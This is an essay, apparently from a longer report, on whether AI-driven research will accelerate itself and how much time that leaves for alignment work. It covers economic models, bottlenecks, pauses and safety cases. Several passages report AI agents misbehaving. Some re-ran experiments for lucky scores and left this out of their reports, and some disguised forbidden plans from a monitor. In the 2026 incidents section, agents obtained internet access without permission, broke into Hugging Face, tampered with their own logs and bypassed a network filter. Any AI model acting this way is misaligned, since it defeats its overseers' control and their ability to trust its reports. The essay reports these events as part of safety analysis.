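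## Will faster research feed on itself, or will bottlenecks stop it?

A company can double its pace of research once and then stay at the new pace for years. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models has to speed up work on the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts this feedback at a little over half the strength needed, although using other published inputs would put it above what is needed.

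### How 12x for employees becomes 2x for the company

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with AI, while METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast. Amdahl's law shows how both could be roughly right. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

The total is 2x when *f* is 55% and 3.75x when *f* is 80%. METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x corresponds to values of *f* between about 25% and 73%. These figures are only illustrative, because the employees compared themselves with a world without AI, while METR's baseline already included some help from Claude.

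Under the same formula, agents would add more by taking on a larger share of the work than by getting faster. If they became 24 times faster at the same 55% of the work, the total speedup would rise only to 2.1x. If they stayed at 12x but took on 95% of the work, it would rise to 7.7x. A company could therefore speed up several-fold while people still did a few of the tasks.

A company can soften this limit by moving staff and chips to whichever step has become the slowest, but large gains at one step often shrink before they reach the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in software development, and MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Amdahl's law would give that increase in releases if coding had been about 36% of the work of producing one. The 180%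 is the top of a range, so the typical gap between coding and releases may be smaller, and a software release is a different product from a research finding. But the study is another reason not to treat Anthropic's code counts as a measure of its research.

### When does progress speed itself up?

Economists describe the feedback with two quantities. Software efficiency, *A*, measures how little computing power a company needs to train a model to a given level. If *A* doubles, half the computing power will do. Research input, *R*, is the total effort that goes into finding improvements, including people, AI agents and experiments. In a standard model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

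*R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes *A* grow only 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same effort produces.

If AI does the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

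| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | Equally long | 1.23 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With λ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so some physical limit would have to take effect first. With λ at 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In this model, then, machines able to design better machines are not enough for an intelligence explosion, contrary to what I. J. Good thought.

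The condition is harder to meet while people still do much of the work, because *R* then rises more slowly than *A*. If quadrupling *A* only doubles *R*, even λ = 1.2 isn't enough, and each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last.

Experiments in which AI improves itself don't yet show whether faster research will feed on itself or be stopped by bottlenecks. Weco's automated research system, AIDE², picked out seven successively better versions of itself, which shows that an AI system can improve itself under controlled conditions. But it hasn't shown that the later versions are better at making further improvements. To show this kind of recursion, researchers would have to give the first and last versions the same starting program and the same budget, and find that the last version improved the program further. They would then have to repeat the comparison over several generations to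 see whether the advantage grew or ran out.

### An estimate of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a version of this model that researchers can compare with data. They ask when progress would become "self-sustaining", meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the company added no more people or computing power. Their condition is

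[ε_{Ȧ,R} / (1 − ε_{Ȧ,A})] · ε_{R,C} · ε_{C,A} > 1

*C* stands for AI capabilities and *Ȧ* for the rate at which software efficiency improves. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The fraction in brackets is the return to research and equals λ/β in the simpler model. The other two terms measure how much improvements in models add to research effort, and how much improvements in software add to the models' capabilities.

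Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Efficiency had roughly tripled each year. So had the inputs, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs gives a return of 1.

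The last term comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the ECI score and get an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI score.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

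The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, nobody had convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though they think it is getting stronger.

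On these figures, a 1% gain in software efficiency leads, through better models, to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A feedback loop well below the threshold could thus more than double the effect of every improvement that people make, without causing runaway growth. So METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace does not show that the company has crossed the threshold.

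*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1 if researchers are very productive, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder.

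### How firm is the 9%?

The 9% probably overstates what AI adds to research. It relies on employees' opinions of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be exaggerated. It also combines one model's index score with a survey about another model. And because research also uses computing power, making employees four times as productive raises research productivity by less than that. If salaries are a third of the cost, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, and an input's influence matches its share of spending, the 4x becomes 1.6x, or about 3% per index point.

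The 9% is also an average over a period when agents were barely useful at the start. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a one-point gain helps researchers more now, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's later polls don't clearly support this. Reported productivity rose from 2.5x in February 2026 to about 12x in October. That increase works out to roughly 8% a point at the recent pace of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index, assuming a point means about the same on both indexes. The polls are weak evidence, but even taken literally they don't show the return passing 15%.

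The threshold is less certain than the 9%. Published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows vary widely, and if the higher ones are right, self-sustaining acceleration is much easier to reach. The table varies only this growth rate, with research inputs tripling each year in every case.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Needed for each ECI point |
|---|---|---|
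| 2.5x (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (the figure in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last figure, 9% a point would be more than enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many agents, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation can't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the economists who made it, call the calibration "very loose" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note that shares the longer paper's title. They also looked at several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, and didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

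### Are there enough chips for experiments?

Experiments use most of a leading company's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its models used only 10%. If agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test only as many as before, nine-tenths of them will have to wait to be tested.

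How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs its own experiment, ten times as many AI researchers add nothing. If labour counts for a third of research and can partly replace computing, they multiply output by about 2.2. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which case is closer to the truth by studying how companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing changed, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of each. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

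The agents also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again if it is already above 1%.

The best reply to this bottleneck is that AI can also make experiments more productive. In Sherburn's test of research taste, Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best expert attempt with less than half the computing power. Agents are also good at making programs run faster, so the same chips can run more experiments. But these gains can't remove the limit for ideas that only a large, long run can test.

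### Is there enough computing for training?

Some improvements in software only pay off in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that between a small scale and the frontier, yearly progress in pretraining efficiency rises from 1.5x to 2.5x. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which *T* is training computing:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. The company would have excellent methods that it couldn't use until it had more chips. Real progress isn't this rigid, but an automated laboratory that tests most of its ideas on small models could face a milder version of this problem.

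Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow because recent gains were expensive and will be hard to repeat. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essay series on AI and computing quotes him as expecting "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes a related prediction about reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's total training computing grows 4.5-fold a year, and the company raises the share that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over 18 months. Its reinforcement-learning computing grows nearly 500-fold in that period, but less than tenfold over the next 18 months if the share stays at 50%.

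In its assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so the company must have got more out of the compute it had. This answers part of this argument. But Ord's prediction is about 2027 and later, so it is consistent with everything METR reported up to October 2026.

Companies can also use better models to earn money and buy more chips. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue growing at this rate could pay for a lot of computing, and investors will fund companies before they have earned the money. This second feedback loop is slower than the software one because it requires building data centres. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through after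 local opposition. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a rate no economy can support indefinitely.

### Will the data run out?

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text used for pretraining. If so, a laboratory full of brilliant automated programmers could still stall, because it can throw out the worst text only once. Anson Ho and colleagues think instead that most algorithmic progress has allowed models to learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter much less.

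Companies increasingly rely on data they make themselves. For reinforcement learning, they need tasks whose answers can be scored reliably, and agents can help build these tasks. According to OpenAI's figures for October, its agents managed this kind of work without human help only 29% of the time. Data therefore remains a partial bottleneck, which better agents would reduce.

Salvaggio raises the deeper problem that the agents in a laboratory are usually copies of the same few models, so they tend to have similar ideas and overlook the same mistakes. He compares this closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. He thinks self-improvement needs varied input and some signal that can replace human judgement.

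AI research does get one such signal from training runs. When a laboratory trains a model with a new method, the results are new information, whatever the agents that proposed the method predicted. The hidden tests in AIDE² served the same purpose. Salvaggio's objection is stronger for qualities that no test measures well, including most of what makes a research question worth asking.

### Can people check it all?

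AI work that passes automatic tests often fails human review. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

Say a researcher needs half an hour to check each piece of an agent's work, and half the pieces are unusable. In an eight-hour day, the researcher can check 16 and keep eight, whether the agents produce 20 or 2,000. If the agents never made mistakes, the researcher could keep all 16. To keep more than that, the researcher would have to check faster or trust some of the work unchecked.

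A company can relax this limit by having AI do some of the checking. It can also send rejected work back with comments, which METR's comparison didn't allow for. Both would help most with ordinary code. Automated review is much riskier for research conclusions, because the reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. If an error they both miss gets into the next model, that model may be worse at detecting it.

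Checking is probably the first bottleneck, since it already limits what researchers can delegate. It is also the only one a company can remove just by deciding to, and a company in a close race could be tempted to do so, even though it would then know less about what its systems are doing.

### The easy ideas go first

In most industries, steady progress has required more and more researchers, as economists found in fields from farming to computer chips. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also found that accumulated knowledge alone did not make further research easy enough for progress to accelerate. Any acceleration in AI would therefore have to come from AI adding enough research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty.

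*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot works quickly but can't reach the high branches. It may pick more than all the human workers in its first week, then find almost nothing left within reach in its second. Someone who measured only the first week would greatly overestimate the robot's value.

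The comparison helps explain why agents can produce impressive improvements overnight without transforming research. Each new model, like a taller robot, brings another burst of easy gains. If companies release better models often enough, these bursts can look like steady acceleration, but they would end soon after the models stopped improving.

Some parts of training also have fixed limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. And if two stages of training each use half the computing, making one of them a hundred times more efficient saves slightly less than half the total. Agents that could improve only one stage would make rapid progress and then stall until they could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as running models efficiently,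 and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

### Naam's objection and METR's twelve months

Ramez Naam estimates that agents do little reliably inside OpenAI and Google, which is a reason to doubt that they are speeding up research much. If he is right, an extra point on the index in the economic model would add much less to research effort than benchmark scores suggest, and the feedback loop would be weak even if chips, data and ideas were plentiful.

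His figures require 80% success without human help, which is a sensible standard for automated research. But METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from AI assisting people. People can use an agent that fails half the time as long as they catch the failures, so the feedback loop can get stronger while agents are still too unreliable to work alone.

Naam can fairly answer that METR's main published measure is itself an index of benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will first accelerate in a narrow range of abilities, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms. If those abilities are enough to make the next model better at the same tasks, the loop could continue without AI getting much better at anything else. Naam's evidence would then be a better guide to general intelligence than to progress on the tasks that feed the loop.

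METR looked for bottlenecks and, according to the text Zvi quotes, saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but wrote that "we are not confident in our current assessment" because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks seemed closest to limiting progress.

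The finding is still stronger evidence than any outside estimate, because METR could see how much computing Anthropic had and what its methods were achieving. But METR's list doesn't mention human checking, and a bottleneck can keep progress from accelerating without stopping it. The 12 months also end in autumn 2027, late enough to cover several of the forecasts of an automated researcher, but Ord's slowdown could begin just afterwards without contradicting METR's finding.

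## How much time does this leave for alignment work?

The most important date for alignment is when AI systems take over AI research, which could be years before they reach general intelligence. From then on, AI systems write the training code, choose the experiments and judge the results used to build the next model. If developers have misjudged how these systems behave when nobody is checking, the flaws they missed may carry over into the models the systems build.

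Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that people who stop doing the research lose the chance to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them. They also calculate how fast progress could become, using Ho and Whitfill's estimate that the returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. An alignment team that then needed a year to understand a new model would finish ten years behind, measured at today's pace of progress. If returns were instead about 1, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, progress would continue at a steady rate.

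Someone who expects AGI in 2050 still needs a separate forecast for automated AI research before concluding that alignment researchers have plenty of time.

### Calendar time, researcher time and compute

Some alignment work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, however many researchers work on it. A large training run can last three months or more, so testing a safety method in one takes that long. Laws and agreements between governments often take longer.

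Researcher time depends on how many people work on a problem and how much AI helps each of them. A team of 60 has 90 person-years before a deadline 18 months away. Doubling the team would give it 180, although the newcomers would need training and the deadline would not change.

Alignment researchers also need computing power to train models in different ways and to run the agents that test them. They compete for chips with colleagues who work on capabilities and with customers who pay to use the models. A company can give its alignment team more chips, but it can't give the team more time in the same way.

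AI agents mainly add researcher time and use up computing power, whereas a slowdown gives both researchers and governments more calendar time. More of one of these resources won't always make up for a shortage of another.

### What a faster pace does to three years

Suppose automated AI research is three years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace is now steadily twice as fast, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, the milestone arrives in 1.5 years. If the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year, the progress made after *T* years, measured in years at the old pace, is

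2(2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

This reaches three when *T* is about 1.03, so the milestone arrives in just over a year. Now suppose AI speeds up alignment work by a factor of only 1.3. These inputs are all assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Pace of AI progress | Milestone arrives in | Alignment work done by then | Delay needed for three years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, no AI help | 3 years | 3 years' worth | None |
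| Steady 2x | 1.5 years | 1.95 years' worth | About 10 months |
| Starts at 2x, doubles yearly | 1.03 years | 1.34 years' worth | About 15 months |

The delays in the last column assume that alignment work continues at 1.3x while the milestone is on hold. If alignment work sped up as much as everything else, the full three years' worth would get done in every row and no delay would be necessary, but governments would still have only the calendar time in the second column.

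The 1.3x is a guess. If agents do part of alignment work ten times faster and don't help with the rest, then by Amdahl's law a 1.3x overall speed-up means they handle about a quarter of the work. They would have to handle 56% to match a steady 2x, and about 73% to keep up in the faster case.

The table also can't show whether three years' worth of work would be enough, because nobody knows how much work alignment requires. That uncertainty causes much of the disagreement about slowing down.

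### Agents that fix alignment failures

The most encouraging evidence on automated alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper gave each team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure to fix in a small model with public weights. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

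Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on three to five benchmarks. For example, an improvement from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap.

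The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which made it hard to succeed by fixing a single benchmark. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gives a geometric mean of 10%, compared with an ordinary average of 26%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method for each of the ten failures improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

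For comparison, they paid 28 human researchers to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and together produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

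Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and UC Berkeley say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, as often happens with methods nobody has debugged. A fairer test would give the researchers the same chips and two days as the agents.

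In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups had the same chance to experiment and did about equally well. This suggests that agents working on a measurable failure don't need an expert to tell them where to begin, although all of them had read the same survey of methods people had already published.

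The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model fees. A team of five working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. For problems of this kind, a company can buy far more research time by running agents than by hiring people for the same money.

Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a more capable successor, which is closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

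### Results that are hard to check

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they all already had tests, and warn that the findings may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Examples include finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, and supervising a system whose work people can't fully understand. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people with flawed judgement won't notice the errors.

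Alignment results are often harder to check than capability improvements. An engineer can check an agent's claim to have made a program faster by timing the program. But if the agent claims to have stopped a model from deceiving people, the engineer also has to rule out that the model has only learned to avoid getting caught, which would produce the same test score.

Agents that overstate their work make this worse. In Epoch AI's experiment, agents repeated training runs until they got a lucky score, then left most of this out of their reports. Some of Chen's agents did the same. An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a better score. Others copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the flagged methods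 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Even a low error rate matters if a company relies on many automated results. If 10% of the agents' safety fixes don't work and reviewers catch four out of five of those, about 2% of accepted fixes will be faulty. A model that depends on 50 accepted fixes would then have a two-in-three chance of containing at least one bad one. That might only annoy users if the fix was for sycophancy, but a faulty test for deception could lead a company to trust a model and then use it to check the next one.

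Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because useful feedback is harder to get. In two days, a chip can run 96 half-hour experiments but only one two-day experiment. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need long and expensive runs to study them. The study also didn't test whether the agents' fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a frontier model.

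Agents could therefore make the measurable part of alignment work many times faster while barely helping with the rest. This makes it plausible that alignment work as a whole is speeding up less than capability work, but the study doesn't measure the difference.

### What the developers say is unsolved

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among Chan's co-authors. In their paper, they write that reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is an unsolved challenge, and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Neither was necessarily speaking for his company, but the admission is significant because OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher. If people can't follow all of that system's work, they will need AI to help supervise it.

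Concern is also common among researchers who have thought about the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies.

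The 20 out of 25 isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues recruited some participants because they had published on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026, so it isn't clear how the same people would answer now.

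A professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research models to themselves. Anthropic already had several unreleased models when METR visited. Alignment researchers elsewhere can't study these models, so they have less calendar time than those with access.

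### Safety cases

One response is to make developers show that a system is safe before they continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (which includes training) and to deploy.

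OpenAI has accepted a looser condition of this kind. After OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the agents can't leave their test environment. It would support this with network records, the results of deliberate attempts to break out, and an explanation of what happens if one barrier fails. Because the model changes during training, evidence from Monday may not apply to the model on Friday. While models are weak, a developer can argue that an escape wouldn't do much harm. Once they are stronger, it has to show that the barriers work or that the model is trustworthy, which requires alignment science that is still missing.

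METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report was right about the danger but did not adequately support its conclusion.

Eli Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are currently the wrong basis for setting the pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that risk assessment is not yet good enough to avoid contested judgement calls, and he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is trustworthy. But the number of chips is a crude measure of danger, and a limit would also hold back harmless research.

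### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The calls for a slowdown grew stronger after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Chan and colleagues describe how they coordinated on a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Anthropic had less severe incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

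Both companies then stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said in September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

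OpenAI's August pause is over. It is unclear how much of the September pause still holds, but OpenAI hadn't stopped using agents for research, since its researchers used them more in October. Anthropic began a further delay in November. Gangwar reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next Claude model from November to January.

### How much time would the proposals gain?

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could have learned little from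 them. Current models have many of the problems that researchers want to study.

His essay links its goal to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the extra time, including more testing and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

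A delay of a year or two roughly fits the time budget above, in which the faster case needs 15 months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a much shorter legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

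Lifland put these waiting periods into his group's forecasting model, with the following median delays.

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks gains even less time, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland's model estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. All these figures are uncertain, and they come from the same group whose model gave a very low chance of the acceleration that METR later estimated. Still, they differ sharply from Amodei's own target. In the faster case of the time budget, alignment researchers lose about 20 months' worth of work.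 A two-month delay would recover 2.6 months' worth at 1.3x, or about an eighth of the loss.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of Claude before people lose control, and no progress during the waits. A 14-day wait for each generation then adds up to 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which would meet Amodei's target. Lifland's estimate is much lower because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. The value of a waiting period therefore depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one.

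Häggström wants the companies to stop unilaterally. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei believes developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. Zvi also reports that the companies haven't given the outside evaluators all the access that employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

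Anthropic gave critics another reason to doubt voluntary promises in February, when it dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Zvi reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists safety measures that cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. The delay gave other companies time to secure their systems, but alignment researchers gained much less time because Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos to speed up their work.

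### Opposition from governments and Nvidia

The heads of the leading companies mostly backed Amodei's first essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, names Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the supporters. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins." Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" and that a Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as another opponent. Nvidia has a commercial interest in faster development because it sells the chips used to train AI, though this doesn't show that his objection is wrong.

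Competition with China is a reasonable objection to an American slowdown, and Amodei shares the concern. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. Lifland agrees that there is a lead but says it is much shorter than the many years he thinks alignment needs. America might therefore gain the year or two Amodei wants by slowing down alone, but the long slowdown Lifland wants would probably need China's agreement. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

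### If the sceptics are right about the date

If automated AI research is decades away, developers can handle alignment much as engineers have handled the safety of cars and aircraft. Developers would release systems, study the failures, fix them and write better rules. Each model would be only somewhat more capable than the last, so most problems would appear while still small. Researchers would also have time to work on questions that take years, and governments could regulate risks they had observed.

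Amodei's argument about 2023 partly supports this view. If alignment research on 2023's models would have taught people little about today's, work on today's models may teach them little about the systems of 2045, especially if Yann LeCun is right that language models will be replaced by something different. Delaying AI could also delay cures for diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

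Chan and colleagues acknowledge other reasons there may be more time. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, and it could speed up safety research. Even very capable systems might change the world slowly, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

However, gradual safety work depends on having enough warning, and faster research would shorten that warning. A government might need two years to pass a law and staff an inspectorate. If it waited until experts agreed that automated AI research was three years away at the current pace, it would have a year to spare only if that pace held. If the pace instead rose to 2x and then doubled every year, automated research would arrive almost a year before the inspectors were ready. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses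 in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges.

Sceptics can't be certain of their dates either. Even the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, and automated AI research could come earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked general intelligence, so research on containing agents and detecting deception is useful whatever the date.

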